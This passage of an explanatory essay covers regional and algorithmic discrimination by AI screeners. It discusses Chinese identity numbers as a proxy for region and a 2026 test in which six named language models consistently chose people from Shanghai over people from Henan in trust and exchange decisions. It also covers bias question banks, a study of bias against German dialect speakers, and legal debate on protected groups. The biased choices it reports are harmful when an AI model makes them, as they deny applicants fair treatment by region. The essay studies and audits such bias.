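The identity number is the most precise of these proxies. The first six of its 18 characters are a code for the county or district where the person was registered when they received the number. Codes for Henan begin with 41 and codes for Shanghai with 31. The code stays the same if the person later moves their registration. The next eight digits are the date of birth, and the 17th digit is odd for men and even for women, so a single column of identity numbers in a dataset contains each person's region, age and sex.

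Employers and lenders need this number to check identity, so they will often have it on file. A model that receives it as an ordinary number could learn a simple rule, such as a lower score for any value that starts with 41, without being given the meaning of the digits. This case is easy to fix, because the employer can keep the number for identity checks and withhold it from the screener.

South Korea's 13-digit resident number posed a similar problem because it included a code for the township of birth. Asia Business Daily's *Abolition of Regional Codes* reports that the government replaced the code with random digits, partly because of concern about regional discrimination. The change took effect in October 2020, according to the same newspaper's *Resident Registration Cards Created to Capture North Korean Operatives*. Most adults still have numbers from before then, so an old number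 in a Korean dataset can still reveal a person's region of birth.

Mei's conflicting signals are useful in a paired test. A tester can change only the registration on her CV from Henan to Shanghai, then restore it and change only the school, and so on. If the score rises only when the registration changes, the screener is responding to registration. Changing every signal from Henan to Shanghai at once would reveal the bias but not which signal caused it.

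### Six models and 34 regions

*Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (Di, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) is the most detailed test of regional bias in language models. It tested three Chinese and three American models on all 34 of China's provincial-level regions, an official count that includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

In the first part, each model rated its "default impression" of people from each region, from 1 to 5, on four traits related to warmth (friendliness, sociability, trustworthiness and caring) and four related to competence (capability, intelligence, diligence and ambition). The gap between the highest- and lowest-rated regions was at least one point for every trait in every model, and reached three points for ambition in two models. The models largely agreed on which regions to rate as competent. They tended to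 rate people from provinces with larger economies as more competent and slightly less warm.

In the second part, the models chose between two people who were identical except for their region. There were nine tasks:

- **Education:** who would do better as an undergraduate, who had more research potential, and whom to send on an international exchange.
- **Work:** who was more likely to have a low-prestige job such as cleaner, a middling one such as nurse, or a high-prestige one such as lawyer.
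- **Social life:** whom to choose as a romantic partner, as a partner on a project, and as the more trustworthy person to handle an important matter.

The 34 regions form 561 pairs. Each model compared every pair in both orders on all nine tasks, for a total of 10,098 comparisons, and the researchers repeated the full set five times. A region's score is the share of its comparisons that it won. A model that always picked the first person would give every region a score of 0.5, because each region came first in half of its comparisons.

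Across the 54 combinations of model and task, the gap in score between the most and least chosen regions ranged from 0.76 to 1.00. In 20 combinations it was 1.00, meaning that one region was chosen in every comparison and another in none. Chance cannot explain gaps this large, because if the models had chosen at random, most scores would have fallen within about six percentage points of 50%.

The table shows how often each model chose the person from Henan or Shanghai in two of the tasks, against all other regions.

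| Model | Exchange: Henan | Exchange: Shanghai | Trust: Henan | Trust: Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 21% | 97% | 25% | 88% |
| GLM-5.2 | 19% | 36% | 24% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39% | 70% | 21% | 76% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 24% | 91% | 6% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 94% | 6% | 91% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 21% | 97% | 0% | 91% |

The trust results match a long-standing prejudice in other parts of China, described by Sixth Tone, that Henan is a home of liars and thieves. The models could have learned this prejudice from Chinese text, and the American models show it at least as strongly as the Chinese ones.

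Results for some other regions are harder to interpret. A model that rejects a person from Xinjiang may be responding to ethnicity, because many people there are Uyghurs, and its answers about Taiwan may reflect politics. In the trust task, the three Chinese models chose the person from Taiwan in 0%, 6% and 12% of comparisons, while GPT-5.4 did so in 73% and Claude-Sonnet-5 in 55%. Henan is a better test of regional origin because about 99% of its people are Han Chinese, the country's majority group.

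The work tasks are weaker evidence of unfair treatment than they appear. When asked who was likelier to have a low-prestige job, all six models chose the person from Henan at least 97% of the time. But the prompt gave no information except the two regions, and many migrants from Henan work in construction and delivery, so the answer may be a reasonable statistical guess. It would become discrimination if a recruiter or screener applied it to Mei.

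The model selects someone in only four of the nine tasks: the exchange, the romantic partner, the project partner and the trusted person. In the other five, it makes a prediction. None of the nine is a hiring decision. But the gaps are as wide in the selection tasks as in the prediction tasks, so the main finding does not depend on the predictions.

The prompts also use only the phrase "is from" a region, without specifying whether this means birthplace, registration or upbringing, so the study cannot show how the models would treat someone like Mei. It cannot detect differences within a province either. Shanghai, for example, has an old prejudice against people from the north of neighbouring Jiangsu but not against those from its south.

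### Does the forced choice exaggerate the bias?

The prompts required the models to pick one person even if the two seemed equally suitable. A critic could object that this turns tiny preferences into huge gaps. If a model ranked the 34 regions in a fixed order and always chose the higher one, the top region would win every comparison and the bottom one would lose every time. The gap between them would be 1.00, even if one extra month of experience would outweigh the model's preferences.

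Di and colleagues mainly measure bias by the standard deviation of the 34 scores, which has the same weakness. For the model with the fixed order, it would be 0.30, the maximum possible in this design. The models' averages across the nine tasks all fall between 0.26 and 0.28, so close to that maximum that the measure can hardly distinguish a mild bias from a severe one.

This probably explains why Claude-Sonnet-5 had the mildest stereotypes of the six models in the rating test but tied with Qwen3.7-Plus for the most uneven decisions. It rated people from Henan 3.0 for trustworthiness, only half a point below its average for all regions, but when it had to choose, it never picked the person from Henan. The ratings also didn't reliably predict the choices. Claude gave people from Hubei and Hunan, two provinces south of Henan, the same 3.0 rating, but chose people from Hubei in 55% of the trust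 comparisons and people from Hunan in 24%.

The objection is right about the size of the bias. The table does not show that a real applicant from Henan would lose to a less qualified one from Shanghai. But real decisions are sometimes forced too. A university with one exchange place has to choose someone, and software that ranks applicants has to put one of them first. When a model decides every close case against the same province, the losses add up. Applicants from Henan could not easily avoid this by applying elsewhere, because the models tended to agree, with an average correlation of 0.74 between two models' rankings for the social tasks.

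A better test would measure how strong the preference is. The tester could let the model answer "no difference", or have it score each candidate separately. The tester could also give the applicant from Henan one more month of experience than the applicant from Shanghai, then increase the gap until the model chooses the applicant from Henan. If one month is enough, the bias matters only in near-ties, but if it takes three years, the employer has a serious problem.

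### Question banks in Chinese and Korean

The Standardization Administration of China expects AI providers to write their own questions to test for discrimination by region. Researchers have published question banks that anyone can inspect, and two of them follow the format of BBQ, an American question bank.

BBQ has no category for region, so a tester who only translated it into Chinese or Korean would not test for regional bias. The Chinese version, CBBQ, by Yufei Huang and Deyi Xiong, has more than 100,000 questions in 14 categories, including separate ones for region and household registration. Separating them is sensible because prejudice against people from Henan is different from prejudice against migrants who lack a local registration, and someone in Shanghai could face either.

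The Korean version, KoBBQ, has about 76,000 questions in 12 categories, one of which is "domestic area of origin". Its developers surveyed Koreans to check that they recognised each stereotype. This is especially important for regional stereotypes, because a German tester could probably guess many Korean stereotypes about men and women but might never have heard of any about the Jeolla region.

These question banks can show that a model relies on a stereotype when it lacks evidence. Like BBQ, they are limited because their questions don't involve people applying for anything. A model could answer "unknown" every time when asked whether the man from Henan or the man from Shanghai stole a phone, and still choose the applicant from Shanghai when filling a vacancy.

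### German dialects

More than 40% of Germans speak a regional dialect. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), Minh Duc Bui and colleagues tested whether language models are biased against these speakers. Some prompts stated that a person spoke a dialect. Others included a sentence in one of seven dialects, such as Bavarian, or the same sentence in standard German, without labeling either one.

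For each signal, the researchers examined which adjectives the models associated with the speaker and which decisions they made about that person. Every model tested linked dialect speakers with more negative traits and showed the same bias in its decisions. Stating that someone spoke a dialect produced a stronger bias than showing the dialect itself. Earlier research on African American English had found the reverse: models produced few negative associations when a prompt named Black people, but strongly negative ones when it showed the dialect.

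One possible reason, which the experiment does not test, is that developers have trained models not to disparage racial groups by name but have paid little attention to Bavarians. The difference affects how an employer should test its software, because a model that behaves well when a prompt names one group may not do so when it names another.

In tests with unlabelled sentences, a model may understand a dialect sentence less well than a standard German one with the same meaning, because models are trained on far more standard German. A low rating could reflect prejudice against the speaker, difficulty with the text or a preference for formal writing. An employer hiring a newsreader may also have a good reason to want standard German. Explicit labels avoid the comprehension problem, because the rest of the prompt is in ordinary German.

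Applicants rarely write CVs in dialect, but a mention of a dialect theatre group, a chat with a recruitment bot or an accent in a recorded interview may reveal their regional origin. A tester could check the first case by submitting the same CV with and without the theatre group. For the interview, a speaker of both the dialect and the standard language could record each answer with and without a regional accent, to keep the voice the same. The tester should also compare the transcripts, because if the software mishears the accented answers, the applicant could lose points before any model evaluates what she said.

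## Whether protected characteristics are the right categories

A German employer that tests its software for bias only on the characteristics listed in the country's equality statute will not check for bias against Bavarians. Most legal lists of protected characteristics also omit poverty, and software can sort people by details that legislators did not consider, such as their web browser. Some researchers therefore want the law to protect more groups, while opponents of disparate-impact law object to comparing groups at all.

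### The case for legal lists

Legislators usually protect a characteristic because people have already been treated badly for having it, and software can repeat that treatment. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) describes an early example. In the 1980s, an employee of St George's, a London medical school, wrote a program to choose among its applicants. He wanted it to reproduce the selectors' past decisions, so he made it deduct points for being female and for not being white. An auditor working from the legal list of protected characteristics would have known to test for sex and race, and would have found both penalties.

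Lists also have democratic authority, because elected legislators debate what goes on them. If auditors chose the groups, a few consultants would decide whose disadvantage counts. Employers can read a list in advance to learn which grounds they must not discriminate on, and a rejected applicant can base a claim on one of them. A finding that a screener disadvantages a listed group, such as women, can lead to compensation, which is usually unavailable to unlisted groups, such as people who dislike football.

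A fixed list also stops a company from choosing convenient groups. If a screener marks down older applicants, its seller has a reason to publish results by handedness instead of age. Wachter (2022) warns in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* that a company can also define groups so mixed that they hide a disadvantage to women.

No single principle explains which characteristics are on the legal lists, so it is hard to say which ones are missing. The law protects religion even though people can change it, and a music school may select for musical talent, which is partly innate. The common belief that the law protects traits nobody can change therefore does not explain the lists. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that scholars usually prefer other reasons for protection, such as prejudice against a group or its history of exclusion. People can still disagree about whether these reasons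 apply to, for instance, obese people or people with little education.

### Wachter's argument

Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford, argues that the law should reach what she calls algorithmic groups. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems sort people into groups that match no protected characteristic, such as dog owners, or people who move a mouse in a certain way.
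2. People often cannot see or influence this sorting, so in practice such a group can be as hard to leave as an innate trait. Wachter calls this artificial immutability.
3. Discrimination law exists to protect people's access to things like education, jobs, loans and housing, and their freedom to plan their lives.
4. Decisions based on algorithmic groups can deny people the same things.
5. The law should therefore protect people against those decisions as well.

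She accepts that these groups fail the usual tests for protection. Dog owners have no history of oppression, and a lender that marks them down need not think less of them. Many algorithmic groups also exist only briefly. Her case therefore depends on people's lack of control, for which she gives five causes:

- The company does not say what it measures.
- It gives only a vague account, for example that "online behaviour" counts, so applicants cannot tell good behaviour from bad.
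- The criteria keep changing.
- The system measures things people do without noticing or intending, such as eye movements.
- The group has no meaning in ordinary language, as with people whose photographs share a pattern of pixels.

There is good evidence that companies sort people in unexpected ways. Some Dutch car insurers charged people more if their flat number included a letter, such as 4A. Wachter also cites a 2013 report that job applicants who used Chrome did better than those who used the browser that came with their computer.

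Groups defined by a trait such as browser choice may still correlate with a protected characteristic. Suppose 30% of applicants over 50 and 10% of younger ones use the default browser, and a screener rejects only those who use it. It accepts 70% of the older applicants and 90% of the younger ones, an impact ratio of 0.78. An ordinary audit by age would catch this, and an older applicant might have a claim for indirect discrimination. For their example of a group that matches no protected characteristic, Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius invent one with exactly the same mix of ages, sexes and ethnicities as the whole country, and they admit that the example is far-fetched.

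Someone who cannot get a mortgage has the same problem whether the lender objected to her sex or to her browser, so the premise about harm is right as far as it goes. But a woman who meets prejudice at one bank may well meet it at the next, and at work too, whereas the next bank may ignore her browser. Rejection based on a browser becomes more like sex discrimination when many companies buy their software from the same supplier, because the software may then reject the same people repeatedly, as the pymetrics study found.

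### Dog owners, browser users and poor people

Dog owners fit the theory badly. They know that they own a dog, and they chose to. If a lender announced that it deducted points for dogs, an applicant could decide whether the loan was worth more to her than the dog. Wachter agrees that dog ownership is a choice, and says that the next question is whether anyone should expect people to give it up. That is a sensible question, but it is the one the law already asks about religion, and it has little to do with artificial immutability. (A rule against guide dogs would be different, because it would disadvantage blind people.)

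Applicants can switch browsers even more easily than they can give up a dog. Only their not knowing that the browser matters stops them from protecting themselves, so the problem is secrecy. Wachter doubts that openness would solve it. In an interview, *How can we protect members of algorithmic groups from AI-generated unfair outcomes?* (Wachter and Sutcliffe, 2022), she points out that a person might lose a job today because of her browser and tomorrow because of her shopping habits. If everyone switched to Chrome, the browser would stop predicting anything and the model would have to rely on a different predictor.

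*AI and anti-discrimination law* (Brand, 2022) says that an applicant's browser might accurately explain why a lender refused a loan without being a valid reason to refuse it. This seems to be the real objection to criteria like this, and it would apply even if everyone knew the rule and could easily change browsers.

Wachter's theory works best for involuntary signals. An applicant who learns that software is scoring her eye movements still cannot do much about them. But unusual eye movements, like a stammer, can be a sign of disability, so existing law would already cover some of the people such software disadvantages most.

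Poor people have a much stronger claim to protection than dog owners under the traditional criteria. Wachter reproduces ten questions by the legal scholar Iyiola Solanke for deciding whether a group is stigmatised. The questions include whether a label has a long history, whether it is used to stereotype, and whether people with the label have little power and struggle to get what they need. The answers for poor people are mostly yes.

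| | Dog owners | Users of one browser | Poor people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know when a system counts it against them | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Could leave the group | Yes, at a cost | Yes, easily | Often not |
| Have a history of stigma | No | No | Yes |
| Lose out in many parts of life | No | No | Yes |

Algorithms can add to this disadvantage without anyone intending it. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe an American online shop that charged rural customers more because they had fewer other shops nearby. City dwellers were richer on average, so the poorer customers paid the higher prices. An auditor could find this by comparing prices across income groups, but in most countries would have no legal reason to.

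Wachter's theory of artificial immutability adds little to the case for protecting poor people. A lender's published minimum income is clear, stable and relevant, so it passes most of her tests even though an applicant cannot simply decide to earn more. The theory is therefore most useful to groups with the weakest claim to protection. Poverty belongs on the list of protected characteristics because of stigma and lasting disadvantage, which are older grounds for protection.

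Making poverty a protected characteristic would not stop lenders from asking about income, as long as they could justify the question. An employer would find it much harder to justify rejecting a warehouse worker because he lived in a poor district. Quebec already protects "social condition", which includes poverty. The European Convention on Human Rights names "property" and "social origin", and courts could read those words to cover poor people.

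### Objections to protecting new groups

Every system that makes predictions about people divides them into groups. Twenty yes-or-no questions can divide them into 1,048,576 groups. If the law forbade unequal treatment between any of these groups, a bank could not distinguish between borrowers.

In her interview with Sutcliffe, Wachter says it would be "mad" to ban all grouping, and that an employer must be free to ask for someone who speaks Spanish. She would make decision-makers justify grouping people by characteristics those people cannot control, but only where the decision could damage someone's chances in life, as in hiring, education or health care. She and Brent Mittelstadt have proposed a "right to reasonable inferences", under which a company would have to show in advance that its data are an acceptable basis for the decision, that its inferences are relevant, and that its methods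 are accurate and reliable. People could then challenge the result.

An example from Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius shows how hard the justification could be to judge. An electricity company finds that 5% of customers with a certain make of car, postcode and range of birth years disappear owing an average of €1,000. It asks everyone in that group for a €1,000 deposit and asks their neighbours for €100. The average loss per customer in the group is only €50, and 95% of them would have paid their bills. But a €50 deposit would cover very little of the debt of a customer who did disappear. Wachter's proposal would improve on this by making the company defend the €1,000 deposit, but she leaves open which defences should succeed.

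Adding new protected grounds could also dilute the existing ones. Listing browser choice next to race would suggest that discrimination based on browser choice is as serious as racial discrimination, and judges might spend their time on minor disputes, such as slightly different taxes for different cars. Wachter says she does not want to protect every conceivable group, and that further discussion is needed on which groups should qualify.

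Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius want legislators to keep a list of example characteristics, end it with words such as "any other ground", and let companies defend any difference in treatment that they can reasonably justify. Courts would demand much stronger reasons for treating people differently by ethnicity than by make of car, as the European Court of Human Rights already does for ethnicity, sex and sexual orientation. Auditors could similarly report results for race and sex separately, however many other groups they tested. An average over 50 groups could hide a serious racial gap, much as a model can reach China's 90% pass mark despite poor answers about one province.

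It may also be better to leave algorithmic groups to other laws. Selbst and Barocas (2022), in *Unfair Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the US Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive business practices covers more companies and more kinds of harm than discrimination law does. A customer whose insurer charged her more for living at 4A would not need to show that she belonged to any particular group, but she could not sue under that power herself and would depend on the commission to act. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2020) finds severe weaknesses in both discrimination and data protection law, and recommends separate rules for each sector. The advantage is that a rule for insurers could specify whether house numbers are acceptable, and a rule for employers could deal with browsers.

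Wachter thinks discrimination law can solve at least part of the problem, but she also draws on her work on data protection, which is the source of the right to reasonable inferences she proposes. Her argument gives good grounds for making companies explain strange criteria in important decisions, but much weaker grounds for treating dog owners as a protected group.

### Whether testing by group invites quotas

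Opponents of disparate-impact law, by contrast, argue that measuring results by race and sex perpetuates crude categories, and that an employer who fears a bad ratio will start hiring by quota. The US Justice Department's June 2026 opinion relied partly on the second argument.

Employers can be tempted to target the impact ratio because they can improve it without treating anyone better. The screener described earlier selected 150 of 500 men and 110 of 500 women. If the employer rejected another 40 men at random, the ratio would rise from 0.73 to 1, but no more women would get interviews. Mélanie Gornet, commenting on Wachter's work, notes that a system that treated everybody badly could count as fair by this kind of measure.

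But the employer still has to decide how to respond to an audit. If the screener deducted points for career breaks, and people with career breaks did the job just as well, the employer could remove the deduction for everyone. More women would get through, and so would more men who had taken time off. Setting a lower pass mark for women, by contrast, would treat individual men worse for being men. Auditors could make the better response more likely by reporting both how a screener's scores differ between groups and whether they predict good work.

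A system can disadvantage people in a category even when nobody records who belongs to it, as the Dutch student grant checks showed. The critics are right that categories can stop being useful, but legislators and auditors can revise them. Views about who deserves protection have changed greatly in the past century, as the law on same-sex couples shows.

### Searching for groups without naming them first

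An auditor can also let a computer look for badly treated groups, as the clustering software did in the Dutch case. A more direct method is to try many combinations of features and see which have unusually low selection rates. For a CV screener, it could work like this:

1. Divide the applicants at random into two halves.
2. In one half, calculate the selection rate for every combination of up to three features.
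3. Pick out the worst-treated groups that are large enough to test.
4. Check whether the same groups also do badly in the other half.

The last step is essential because it filters out most false alarms. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 9,920 such groups. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the first half would produce about 500 false alarms even with a fair screener, but few would appear again in the second half.

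Suppose 10,000 people apply for a job and the search finds 400 who applied on their phones, late at night, from more than 20 kilometres away. The screener selects 12% of them and 30% of everyone else. The second half of the data, which includes 200 of these people, shows the same rates, with a z-score of about 5.5, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Perhaps they work night shifts and filled in the form on the bus. An auditor using a legal list of protected characteristics would not have found this group.

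The search works better as an addition to the legal list than as a replacement for it. It can only combine recorded features, so it will not find a gap for Bangladeshi applicants if the data don't include ethnicity. It will also find groups that do badly for good reasons, such as people without a licence applying to drive a forklift. Someone still has to decide whether each group's treatment is unfair, and an auditor who wanted to please the employer could publish only the harmless findings.

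The late-night applicants would probably have no claim in Britain or under the EU directives, because applying by phone at midnight is not a protected characteristic. They could try claiming indirect discrimination. If 60% of them are women, compared with half of the other applicants, the screener selects 29.1% of all women and 29.4% of all men. The impact ratio is 0.99, so a court would see almost no disadvantage to women. But if nearly all 400 came from one small ethnic group, the same search result could be the first evidence in a strong case.

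Even a group defined entirely by protected characteristics may have no discrimination claim. In *Parris* (2016), a man challenged a pension scheme that paid a survivor's pension to a civil partner only if the couple had formed their partnership before the employee turned 60. He could not meet that condition because Irish law did not recognise civil partnerships until after he had turned 60. The rule shut out gay men of his generation. The EU's Court of Justice held that a rule that did not discriminate by age alone or by sexual orientation alone could not discriminate by the combination of the two.

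Open lists may help such groups more, though only a little at present. The European Court of Human Rights interprets "other status" by reference to the grounds that the Convention names, so the late-night applicants would have to explain how their status resembles those grounds. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius propose a general clause under which the applicants could ask a court to make the employer justify its screener, without first having to prove a link to sex, age or ethnicity.
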